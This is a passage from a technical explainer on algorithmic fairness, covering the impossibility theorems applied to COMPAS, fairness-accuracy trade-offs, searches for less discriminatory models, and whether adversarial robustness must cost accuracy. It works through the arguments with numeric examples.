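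This argument applies to scores from human judges as well as algorithms, and to any subject. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a test for carriers of a disease that is more common in women than in men. The test's estimates must be systematically too high or too low for at least one sex, or differ on average between healthy men and healthy women, or differ on average between male and female carriers.

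Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a version for yes-or-no ratings such as "higher risk". Equal PPV takes the place of calibration, and equal false positive and false negative rates take the place of the balance conditions. The result follows from an identity that holds in every group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The identity follows from counting the higher-risk ratings in a group of N people. Of these, pN have the outcome, and a share 1 − FNR of them are rated higher-risk, so there are pN(1 − FNR) correct higher-risk ratings. The other (1 − p)N people receive (1 − p)N × FPR mistaken ones. Since PPV is the share of higher-risk ratings that are correct, the ratio of mistaken to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing the mistaken count by the correct count, setting the result equal to this ratio and solving for FPR gives the identity.

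Suppose a rating has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 2,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 1,000 | 400 |
| Correct higher-risk ratings (70% of them) | 700 | 280 |
| All higher-risk ratings (80% of them correct) | 875 | 350 |
| Mistaken higher-risk ratings | 175 | 70 |
| People without the outcome | 1,000 | 1,600 |
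| False positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

The group with the lower base rate has fewer people with the predicted outcome, so it receives fewer higher-risk ratings and fewer mistaken ones. Those mistakes are also spread over more people without the outcome, so the group's false positive rate is lower. Moving the cut-off doesn't remove the gap in error rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (October 2026) plots a calibrated score for groups with base rates of 50% and 30% and finds no threshold at which the gap closes.

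The identity also shows how much of the COMPAS gap in false positive rates the base rates account for. When PPV and FNR are equal, the ratio of the two false positive rates equals the ratio of the two values of p/(1 − p), which is 1.63 in Broward County. The actual ratio was 1.91. If COMPAS had given white defendants the same PPV and FNR as black defendants, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been 27% instead of 23%, still far below the 45% for black defendants. The base rates therefore made some imbalance unavoidable at equal PPV, but part of the actual gap arose because the tool missed a far smaller share of black reoffenders than of white ones.

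### Dropping one condition at a time

Equal error rates are easy to achieve if the PPV may differ. In the worked example, a rating could have an FPR of 17.5% and an FNR of 30% in both groups. Its PPV would then be 80% in the group with the higher base rate and 50% in the other, so a positive rating would be much less reliable in the second group.

With equal base rates, the three conditions on scores are compatible. Giving everyone the base rate as their score always satisfies them, but that score is useless for telling people apart. A more informative score may or may not satisfy all three.

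Checking the identity reveals a slightly wider exception than perfect prediction, which is usually given as the other exception to both theorems. If everyone rated high-risk reoffends, the PPV is 100% and the FPR is zero in both groups, whatever the base rates. Both groups can then have an FNR of 30%, which makes all three measures equal across the groups even though three in ten reoffenders are rated low-risk. The theorem about scores does not allow this exception, because calibration applies to low scores too. In this example, people rated low-risk would have a 23% risk of reoffending in a group with a base rate of 50%, but a 7% risk in a group with a base rate of 20%. The exception hardly matters for COMPAS, because no court has a tool whose high-risk ratings are always right.

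Calibration is a condition on scores, while equal PPV is a condition on the decisions someone makes with them. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Reich and Vijaykumar used this difference to work out when a calibrated score can lead a rational decision-maker to decisions with equal error rates.

For example, a tool could give two scores in each group: 80% and 27% in a group with a base rate of 50%, and 50% and 8% in a group with a base rate of 20%. If 70% of the future reoffenders and 17.5% of the others in each group get that group's higher score, every score is calibrated, up to rounding. A judge who detains everyone with a score above 40%, regardless of group, then has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in both groups.

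Both theorems hold for this tool. Future reoffenders' scores average 64% in one group and 37.5% in the other, so the scores aren't balanced, and the PPV is 80% in one group and 50% in the other. The result is useful to a designer who wants calibrated scores and decisions with equal error rates, but not to one who also wants equal PPV. The decisions will also usually be less accurate than they could be.

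Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, kept calibration and relaxed the conditions on errors. They measured errors with average scores, so a group's false positive rate is x in the proof above and its false negative rate is 1 − y. A designer can keep the scores calibrated and equalise false positives, false negatives, or one weighted sum of the two, but adding a second such condition restores the impossibility.

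Pleiss and colleagues' method makes the scores worse for the group with the smaller error. It replaces the scores of some randomly chosen members of that group with the group's base rate. Suppose the false positive rate is 15% in a group with a base rate of 50%, and 10% in a group with a base rate of 20%. Replacing half of the second group's scores raises its false positive rate to 15%, but it also raises its false negative rate from 40% to 60%, while the first group's false negative rate stays at 15%. Pleiss and colleagues proved that no calibrated alternative has lower errors, assuming the original scores were the best available.

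The researchers tested the method on three datasets. For predicting heart disease in middle-aged and older adults, it made the predictions only slightly worse, because the two groups' weighted errors were already similar. For predicting income, equalising false negatives between men and women widened the gap in false positives. The method could not work for COMPAS, because matching the false positive rate of black defendants would have required scores for white defendants that were worse than giving them all the same number. The researchers preferred to improve the predictions for the group with the larger errors, by collecting more data or more relevant facts. This moves the tool towards the perfect-prediction exception, although nobody can say in advance how far.

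Replacing one familiar criterion with another rarely avoids the conflict, because any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible when base rates differ. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites this result and extends the analysis from particular combinations to every finite checklist of criteria.

### When the conditions hold only roughly

Exact equality is a strict condition that few practitioners need. In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues supposed that practitioners would accept differences of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points. They put FPR, FNR and PPV on a grid with one-point steps and counted the combinations that satisfy the identity. They found 3,640 with no tolerance, all for groups with equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. At five points, many combinations remained for groups whose base rates differed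 by less than 20 points.

Broward County falls within that range. Its base rates are 51% and 39%. At those rates, the following figures satisfy the identity, and no measure differs by more than five points between the two groups.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 65% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 50% | 45% |
| False positive rate | 28.5% | 23.8% |

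The gap in false positive rates is less than five points here, compared with 21 in the actual data. But the tool would miss half of the black reoffenders instead of 28%, and a court would probably have to use a higher cut-off for black defendants than for white ones. The identity shows only that these numbers are consistent with each other. We would need the data to check whether COMPAS scores could produce them.

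This seems to contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, who proved an approximate version of their own theorem. If the three conditions hold approximately, they showed, then the groups must have approximately equal base rates or the prediction must be approximately perfect. How much this rules out depends on the constants. Let ε be the relative error that one tolerates in each condition. Then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or people with the outcome have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

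f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

For tolerances of 1%, 5% and 10%, f is about 0.11, 0.32 and 0.54. A tolerance of 5% therefore counts base rates up to 32 points apart as "approximately equal", and the gap in Broward County is only 12 points. The theorem can't rule out approximate fairness there, but it doesn't show that approximate fairness is possible either, since showing that would take an example.

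The tolerances also differ in kind, because Bell and colleagues use percentage points and the approximate theorem uses proportions. False positive rates of 28.5% and 23.8% are within five points of each other, but the higher one is 20% larger than the lower. The difference matters a lot for rare errors, since rates of 1% and 6% are also within five points, but the higher is six times the lower.

Bell and colleagues then looked for fair selections in five real datasets. They used an optimiser to pick a given number of people, 30% of them wrongly, so that all three measures were nearly equal between groups. For predicting employment in New York, it succeeded with both sexes and with four racial groups, however many people it had to pick. It failed for a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates of rural and urban pupils differed by 18 points. It also failed for a Ukrainian-language exam,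 where boys and girls differed by only six points but the overall base rate was 7%. Fair selections are easier to find when the groups' base rates are close together, and when base rates are near 50%.

The optimiser used everyone's true outcomes to make its selection, though. Its result proves that a fair selection exists in the data, but a court or a bank has to choose before it knows who will reoffend or default. So even if the data distribution allows the conflict to be avoided, a real decision-maker may not have the information needed to avoid it.

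### Changing the base rates

All of these results treat the base rates as fixed, but people's behaviour can depend on the consequences of being classified. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) models this dependence. In the model, an authority classifies people as complying with a rule or breaking it, and fines those it classifies as breaking it. The authority first adds randomness to its classifications until the error rates are equal in two groups. It then sets the fine for each group so that the same share of both groups complies. The error rates and base rates are now both equal, so by the identity the PPV is equal too.

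The drawback is that two people with the same classification may pay different fines because they belong to different groups. Penn and Patty call the condition that rules this out "equal stakes", and show that it sometimes conflicts with the other criteria but is compatible with them in a broad range of circumstances. They note that income-scaled penalties and means-tested benefits already attach different consequences to the same decision. This escape also requires an outcome that people can choose in response to incentives, such as whether they comply with a rule, and not one like whether they carry a disease.

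### Whether fairness requires equal error rates

The theorems prove that certain conditions conflict, but this makes a system unfair only if fairness requires all of them. Brian Hedden argued in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that fairness does not require equal error rates. His argument rests on an imaginary case in which everyone in a population receives a coin labeled with its chance of landing heads, then goes to one of two rooms at random. An algorithm uses the number on each person's coin as the score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. The coins then land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

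| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with 12.5% | 10 with a 60% chance of heads, 10 with 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm ignores which room a person is in, and no other method would predict better. Hedden considers it perfectly fair. It still makes more mistakes in room B, because the coins there are closer to 50% and harder to predict. The base rates are equal in both rooms, so the disparity doesn't depend on the unequal base rates that the impossibility theorems assume. Of eleven statistical criteria in the literature, the example leaves only calibration within groups as a possible requirement of fairness. It rules out equal PPV along with equal error rates, so the argument undermines Northpointe's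 measure as well as the journalists'.

One counterexample refutes the claim that unequal error rates always make an algorithm unfair. Hedden explicitly says that it shows much less about COMPAS. In the counterexample, nobody has been oppressed for being in room B, and the room doesn't affect the coins. Unequal error rates may still be evidence of a problem, such as a tool that relies on race or a proxy for it. A fair prediction can also contribute to an unjust decision, in which case the decision or the wider society might need to change rather than the algorithm.

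Even calibration can conflict with another plausible requirement, that a fair algorithm must ignore group membership. If the coins have no labels, but every coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B has a 30% chance, the only calibrated method is to score people by their room. Anyone who holds both requirements has to give one up, and Hedden is inclined to give up the rule against using group membership.

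Critics have questioned whether conclusions about the coins apply to people. A coin's label gives the chance for that particular coin, whereas a defendant's risk score comes from the records of other people who partly resemble the defendant. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a paper written with Eleonora Viganò and others, which argues that morally different types of prediction need different fairness constraints. If that is right, a fairness criterion that is irrelevant to coins can still matter for defendants.

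Other philosophers have changed the criteria. In *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, Beigang (2023) modifies both equal error rates and predictive parity to make them compatible.

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari apply their principle to decisions instead of predictions. Under this principle, people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their race or other morally arbitrary traits. If defendants should be released because they will not in fact reoffend, the principle requires equal false positive rates. If they should be released because the evidence available at the time shows a low risk, it requires something closer to equal treatment of equal scores. People who accept the principle can therefore still disagree about COMPAS.

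### What the theorems leave to ethics and to the facts

The theorems show that Northpointe could not have produced a tool with equal PPV and equal error rates for groups with these base rates, unless the tool never wrongly flagged anyone. That trade-off is fundamental given the definitions, the base rates and the limits of prediction. The theorems do not determine which measure a court should equalise, because fairness is, as Chouldechova put it, "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

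The choice depends partly on what the rating is for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads only to a second look, because the main harm is missing someone. For detention, it favours equal false positive rates, because each false positive is someone detained who would not have offended. For a score that a doctor interprets with a single threshold, it favours calibration.

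Chouldechova shows how to translate unequal error rates into unequal penalties. Suppose a court held everyone rated higher-risk for 30 extra days. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the average difference in detention between black and white defendants would be 30 days times the difference in false positive rates, or about 6.4 days on the Broward County figures. If a higher-risk rating led to an offer of drug treatment instead, the same error rates could favour black defendants.

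The base rates are an empirical question, and the COMPAS data measure them through arrests. Suppose that half of each group commits a new crime, but police arrest 80% of the offenders in one group and 50% in the other. The recorded base rates would be 40% and 25%. A score perfectly calibrated for arrests would then overstate the difference in actual crime between the groups. The theorems would apply to the recorded outcome even though the true base rates were equal. Finding out whether this happened in Broward County requires evidence about policing that is not in the scores or the arrest records.

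## Finding out whether a constraint costs anything: fairness and accuracy

A court that has settled on one fairness criterion may still lose accuracy by enforcing it. A constraint can't improve on the best possible rule, so many researchers assumed this loss, but that reasoning doesn't show how large it is. Testing the claim means comparing the best rules with and without the constraint, and checking whether the recorded outcomes used to score them are correct.

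### Why one threshold is best

The strongest case for a cost comes from Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. They consider a judge who must decide which defendants to detain before trial. Let p be the probability that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and let c be the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes. Detaining that defendant brings an expected net benefit of p − c, so the total benefit of a rule is

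sum of (p − c) over everyone it detains.

The sum is largest when it includes every positive term and no negative one. The judge should therefore detain exactly those defendants whose risk is at least c. Race doesn't appear in the formula, so the best rule applies the same threshold to everyone.

Now suppose the court detains white defendants above a risk of 10% and black defendants above 20%. It will release some black defendants with a risk of 19% and detain some white defendants with a risk of 11%. Detaining one of those black defendants instead of one of those white defendants would keep the number of detainees the same and prevent 0.08 violent crimes on average. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that the best rule that equalizes detention rates or false positive rates across groups sets a separate threshold for each group. Unless those thresholds happen to be equal, the constraint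 leads to more violent crime than a single threshold that detains the same number of people. This can happen even when the groups have the same average risk, because one group may have more people at the extremes.

To estimate the size of the trade-off, they trained a risk model on 3,377 defendants from Broward County to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. The model did not use race, and they assumed that the court would detain 30% of the defendants. A single risk threshold for everyone detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among those with no such arrest, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white ones. The table compares three fairer rules with the single threshold.

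| What must be equal between the groups | Detainees whom the single threshold would release | Estimated rise in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Detention rate | 17% | 9% |
| False positive rate | 14% | 7% |
| Detention rate among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

These losses come from requiring exact equality. In *The cost of fairness in classification*, Menon and Williamson (2017) worked out how error grows as the requirement tightens. Their "fairness frontier" gives the smallest extra error with which any classifier can reach a given level of fairness. The extra error is zero up to the level that the best unconstrained classifier already reaches, so in Broward County a rule that allowed a 22-point gap in detention rates would add no error. Past that point the extra error can only stay level or rise. For some measures, including the gap in selection rates, each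 further step towards equality adds at least as much error as the one before.

How much a fairness constraint can be tightened before it reduces accuracy depends on how closely the outcome is correlated with group membership. In one of Menon and Williamson's examples, people have scores spread evenly from −1 to 1, and those above 0 have the outcome. If the group boundary is also at 0, a perfect classifier selects everyone in one group and nobody in the other. If the boundary moves to 0.5, it selects everyone in the upper group and a third of the lower one, so the gap in selection rates falls from 100 to 67 percentage points with no loss of accuracy. Menon and Williamson stress that this trade-off comes from the problem, not the technique. In the terms used here, it is fundamental given the definition of fairness, the data distribution and the information in the inputs.

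### Four public programmes

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020), Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani tested whether making predictions fairer reduced accuracy in four settings where a programme can help only a limited number of people. Three were projects with government agencies, and the fourth used public data from a crowdfunding site for teachers.

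| Setting | Selected for help | Base rate | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Kansas | 500 people at risk of returning to jail | 12% | Race and ethnicity |
| Housing inspections, California | 500 properties at risk of a serious violation | 43% | Neighbourhood income |
| School support, El Salvador | 10,000 students at risk of dropping out | 25% | Age relative to grade |
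| Classroom crowdfunding, United States | 1,000 projects at risk of going unfunded | 24% | School poverty |

They measured accuracy by precision (also called positive predictive value) among those selected, and fairness by recall, the share of people in need whom the programme reaches. Without adjustment, recall was 50% higher for white people in the mental health project, and the gap between groups in the school project reached 250%.

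The adjustment was simple. They ranked people by risk within each group and calculated what share of the group's needy members the programme would reach at each point down the list. They then chose the number of places for each group that made these shares equal while keeping the total number of places fixed. They tested these numbers on people from a later period, to avoid reusing the data used to choose them.

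Disparities shrank substantially, and average precision changed by at most one percentage point in each setting, or five people on a list of 500. None of these changes in precision was statistically significant. With only five to ten time periods per setting, this is weak evidence that reducing disparities did not lower precision at all, but the estimated changes are small.

The adjusted rule, like the one in Broward County, sets a separate threshold for each group, yet the results differ, partly because they are reported in different units. If a court detains 300 of 1,000 defendants and 100 of the 700 it releases commit a violent crime, a 7% rise means seven more such people among those released and seven fewer among the detainees. Precision then falls by 7/300, or 2.3 points. That is still more than twice the largest loss in the four programmes, but the gap is much smaller than "7%" and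 "under one point" suggest.

The number of correct selections lost equals the number of people swapped times the average difference in risk between those who leave the list and those who join it. If 20 people with an average risk of 38% replace 20 with an average risk of 42%, the list loses less than one correct selection. In the imaginary court, the rule with equal false positive rates swaps 42 people (14% of 300), so a loss of seven implies an average difference of about 17 percentage points.

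Rodolfa and colleagues suspect that short lists keep the loss of accuracy small. Near the top of a ranking, people in need are common on both sides of the threshold, so a small shift in the threshold may equalise recall. They expect larger losses where resources are less scarce, or where the available data predict need much less accurately for one group. They did not test these explanations directly, although in the mental health project precision barely changed at any list length they tried.

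### When the recorded outcomes are biased

All the results so far treat the recorded outcome as the truth. Suppose a company trains a hiring model on 1,000 past applicants, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. Half of each group has a strong CV. 80% of applicants with strong CVs and 20% of those with weak ones are actually qualified, but the managers who assessed the applicants recorded half of group B's qualified applicants as unqualified.

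| | Qualified in truth | Qualified on record |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, 400 strong CVs | 320 | 320 |
| Group A, 400 weak CVs | 80 | 80 |
| Group B, 100 strong CVs | 80 | 40 |
| Group B, 100 weak CVs | 20 | 10 |

A model trained to match the records will accept people with strong CVs from group A and reject everyone in group B, because even among those with strong CVs in group B, most are recorded as unqualified. The company could instead require equal opportunity, which means that the model must accept the same share of qualified people in both groups. Of the rules that meet this requirement, the one that matches the records best accepts everyone with a strong CV, and so accepts 80% of the qualified people in each group.

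| Rule | Accuracy on the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accept strong CVs from group A only | 79% | 74% |
| Accept strong CVs from both groups | 77% | 80% |

The fairer rule is two points less accurate when judged by the records, but its true accuracy is six points higher. The constraint argument still holds, because the fairer rule does score worse on the objective the model was trained on, but the company cared about a different objective.

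The example follows a model in Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*. Let r be group B's share of the population, η the share of people whose true label differs from what the best classifier predicts, and ν the share of group B's qualified members whom the records mislabel. Given unlimited data, equal opportunity leads training to the truly best classifier if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0.

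Here r is 0.2, η is 0.2 and ν is 0.5, so the left side is 0.44. The left side would stay positive even if the managers had mislabelled nearly all of group B's qualified applicants. When the condition fails, rejecting everyone in both groups makes fewer errors on the records than the best classifier does, so training produces a classifier that rejects everyone.

The proof also assumes that the groups have equal base rates, that the best classifier is equally accurate for both, and that a qualified person's chance of being mislabelled doesn't depend on their CV. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the proof to any data distribution, provided that the best classifier is fair and meets a robustness condition.

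If the company also required equal false positive rates on the same data, it would have to abandon the best rule, whose false positive rate on the records is 20% for group A and 40% for group B. Demographic parity conflicts with accuracy when qualified people are missing from the data rather than mislabelled. Suppose that CVs predict perfectly and half of each group is qualified, but half of group B's qualified applicants never reached the files. Only a third of the remaining group B applicants are then qualified, so a rule that accepts equal shares of both groups has to make mistakes.

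Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, showed the reversal by simulation. They treated the reoffending recorded in the COMPAS data as true, then made a corrupted copy of the labels. They also resampled the test data to make the true outcome independent of the group. The fairer classifiers were less accurate when scored against the corrupted labels but more accurate when scored against the true ones. Without the resampling, fairness lowered accuracy even on the true labels when the label bias was milder, and raised it only when the bias was severe.

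Corrupting the sample caused a different problem. When Wick and colleagues removed positive examples of one group from the training data, two methods that enforced fairness on those data overcompensated and became unfair to the other group. A method that enforced fairness on a large unlabelled sample without this distortion remained fair and accurate. *How to Be Fair?* later explained Wick and colleagues' results mathematically, and also found cases where minimising a measure of unfairness does not produce the fairest outcome.

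None of this shows that real labels are biased. The invented company's records would look the same if the managers had been right and group B had fewer qualified applicants, and then the two-point loss of accuracy would be real. Telling which is true takes outside evidence, as it does for the arrest records in Broward County. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that the racial distribution of arrests for violent crime broadly matches victims' reports and people's own accounts of offending. That makes label bias a less likely explanation of their result than it would be for minor offences, where police have more discretion.

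### How a constraint can be free

Even if the labels are right, a fairness requirement can leave accuracy intact or improve it when the original model was not the best one available. For example, if a model underestimates risk in one group, lowering the threshold for that group improves both recall and precision. Trained models often have faults like this, which may account for some of what Rodolfa and colleagues found. Corbett-Davies and colleagues rule out such faults in their proof by assuming that the judge knows each defendant's true risk given the available information.

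A requirement can also leave accuracy unchanged because many models are about equally accurate, which is known as model multiplicity. Suppose a lender has 500 applicants from each of two groups, and half of each group would repay. One model wrongly rejects 100 good applicants, all from the second group, and so approves 250 people from the first group and 150 from the second. Another wrongly rejects 50 from each group and approves 200 from each. Both are 90% accurate, but the first has a 20-point gap in approval rates and the second has none. As *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) points out, models with the same accuracy can differ in robustness and ease of explanation as well as fairness.

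### Searching for less discriminatory models

Multiplicity has legal consequences in the United States. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) sets out the three steps of a typical disparate-impact case in employment. The plaintiff shows that a neutral-looking practice affects groups differently, and the employer answers that the practice serves a legitimate business need. The plaintiff can then win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same need, and that the employer could have found it without undue hardship.

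Proving that a less discriminatory algorithm exists is harder than it seems. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows that somebody can nearly always construct a rule that looks better on existing data. For example, a plaintiff could propose approving exactly those past applicants who repaid, and every applicant since. This rule would be perfectly accurate on the past applicants and show no disparity among the new ones, but no lender could use it. Developers guard against such rules by testing on data not used to build the model, but a court has no such data. The paper therefore defines a less discriminatory algorithm by its reasonably projected performance on future applicants, which leaves part of the decision to judgment.

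They also calculated when the data distribution alone forces a trade-off. Let a rule's utility be its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. A rule with equal selection rates and at least the same utility exists whenever the current utility is no higher than

1 − min(n₁/n₊, n₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups with the higher and lower base rates, b₁ and b₂ are those base rates, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people with and without the outcome. With ProPublica's figures for Broward County, the limit is 0.91. COMPAS has a utility of about 0.30, so the base rates don't prevent a rule that is just as useful and classifies the same share of each group as higher-risk.

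This doesn't contradict the losses Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated, because the calculation, like Bell and colleagues' optimiser, allows rules that use each person's actual outcome. The conflict in Broward County is therefore incidental if we consider only outcomes and group sizes, but it may be fundamental given what a court can know about a defendant. Laufer and colleagues warn that such alternatives may not be available or easy to find. They also proved that finding the least discriminatory rule is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. A firm with full information about the population could still bring discrimination as close to the minimum as it liked.

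To see what an ordinary search achieves, they trained thousands of models by resampling the training data or changing the random seed. They drew up to 100 models at a time, picked the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of data, and tested it on another. The changes below compare the chosen model with the average candidate on the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year.

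| Model and search | Change in gap (points) | Change in utility (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampling | −4.5 | −1.1 (not significant) |
| Logistic regression, resampling | −1.7 | −1.9 |
| Random forest, new seed | −0.6 | +1.3 |
| Random forest, resampling | −1.0 | +1.2 |

The random forests became slightly fairer and more useful, but logistic regression lost more utility than it gained in fairness. On German Credit, a much smaller dataset with little initial disparity, the search produced no significant improvement. Even on Adult, the random forest that looked fairest among those resampled was the fairest on new data only 37% of the time. A firm searching in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later proves less discriminatory, and Laufer and colleagues caution against punishing the firm for that.

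A firm also needs to know when it may stop searching for a less discriminatory model. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) say it should continue while the expected reduction in disparity from another model is worth more than the cost of training it. This reduction is unknown, but their method uses the models trained so far to calculate an upper limit that holds with high probability. The firm can use a low limit as evidence in court that more retraining would achieve little. On public credit and housing data, the actual gain per extra model had fallen to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than ten.

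The certificate covers only repeated runs of one training procedure, so other inputs, more data or a different kind of model might still reduce the disparity. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) tests more broadly whether any algorithm using the same inputs would be at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and strictly better in at least one respect. The null hypothesis is that no such algorithm exists. Rejecting it is evidence that the firm could have done better, but failing to reject it may only mean that the sample was too small.

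## Comparing a proof's assumptions with real data: robustness and accuracy

Anyone can check whether a fairness theorem applies to two groups by comparing their base rates. Proofs about robust classifiers are harder to apply because they often concern a data distribution that researchers invented. Such a proof can be correct and still not apply to photographs. To find out whether it applies to real data, one has to identify the property of the invented data that makes robustness conflict with accuracy, then look for that property in the real data.

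### An invented world with a forced trade-off

The best-known proof comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. In their invented world, each example has a label, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a list of numbers called features. The classifier has to work out the label from two kinds of feature:

- **One strong feature.** It equals the label 95% of the time and the opposite label otherwise.
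- **Many weak features.** Each follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. The curve's centre is η for examples labelled +1 and −η for the others, where η is a small number.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean lies three standard deviations from zero. A classifier that uses the sign of this average and ignores the strong feature is therefore right 99.9% of the time.

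Now suppose an adversary can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. For an example labelled +1, subtracting 0.06 from each weak feature moves the centre of their average from 0.03 to −0.03, so the averaging classifier is wrong 99.9% of the time. The same change is too small to flip the strong feature, whose two possible values are 2 apart, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

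The theorem covers every possible classifier. Let p be how often the strong feature matches the label. If a classifier's standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ × p/(1 − p).

With p at 0.95, the multiplier is 19.

| Standard accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

The proof uses an attack that makes some examples of one class look like examples of the other. Take an example labelled +1 whose strong feature is correct. After the attack, its strong feature still indicates +1, but its weak features look like those of a −1 example. An ordinary −1 example looks exactly the same when its strong feature happens to be wrong, so any classifier that labels one of them correctly mislabels the other.

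A classifier with 99% standard accuracy misclassifies 1% of ordinary examples, so it can misclassify at most a fifth of the 5% whose strong feature is wrong. It can therefore be right about at most a fifth of the attacked examples whose strong feature is correct, or 19% of all examples. To reach 19%, it must misclassify every attacked example whose strong feature is wrong, and distributing its mistakes differently only lowers the total.

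Unlimited data would not remove the trade-off, because the argument applies to any classifier, even one designed with perfect knowledge of the distribution. The trade-off is fundamental given the data distribution and the adversary's limit. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a related result for another invented distribution, made of Gaussian clusters. Except in a special case, adversarial training on this distribution leaves the standard error above its minimum even with unlimited data.

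### From the invented world to real images

Tsipras and colleagues made a weaker claim about real images. They wrote that the accuracy lost in practice "may" be inevitable and that their analysis "potentially explains" it. They also acknowledged that their invented task implicitly assumes no classifier is both robust and very accurate. Later writers often describe the result less carefully. Bunzel, for example, credits them with showing that the trade-off is inherent, which is true of the invented task but goes beyond what they claimed for real images.

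"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" also tests whether real images behave like the invented data in its proof. The researchers trained linear classifiers, which add up weighted pixel values, to tell 5s from 7s in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were only faintly related to the label, while adversarial training used only the strongly related ones. When the researchers applied ordinary training to the strongly related pixels alone and then gradually added weaker ones, standard accuracy rose and robustness fell, as with the invented data. This supports the paper's explanation, but only for a very simple classifier choosing between two digits.

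One objection is that people recognise pictures accurately and are hard to fool. Tsipras and colleagues replied that people do worse than the best networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. They added that even if a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust, current networks may depend on these patterns and lose accuracy when training rules them out. This second reply would explain the loss in current networks, but it doesn't imply that every classifier must lose accuracy to become robust.

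### Measuring the distance between classes

The theorem needs classes that overlap. The weak features follow bell curves, which extend forever in both directions, so any combination of their values can occur with either label. The strong feature also sometimes doesn't match the label. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether real images of different classes are close enough for an adversary to turn one into the other in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*.

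The distance between two images here is the largest difference in any one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the same measure used for the usual attack limit. A distribution is r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart.

| Dataset | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes | Usual attack limit |
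|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few faulty images, such as duplicates with two different labels. In all four datasets, the closest images of different classes are more than twice the attack limit apart, so attacks within that limit can't make two images from different classes identical.

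Yang and colleagues then proved that an r-separated distribution always has a classifier with perfect standard and robust accuracy. The classifier assigns each picture to the class with the nearest possible member. A picture of a cat is at distance 0 from the class of cats and at least 2r from every other class. If an adversary moves it by less than r, it is still less than r from the class of cats and more than r from every other class, so the classifier still labels it a cat. If all CIFAR-10 images were as far apart as the training images, an attack of 0.031 would leave the picture within 0.031 of the class of cats and at least 0.181 from any other class.

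The distances this classifier uses change gradually as the picture changes, a property called local Lipschitzness. Yang and colleagues suggest that training methods should aim for this property, and they conclude that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to neural networks and image classification.

### What a separated sample leaves open

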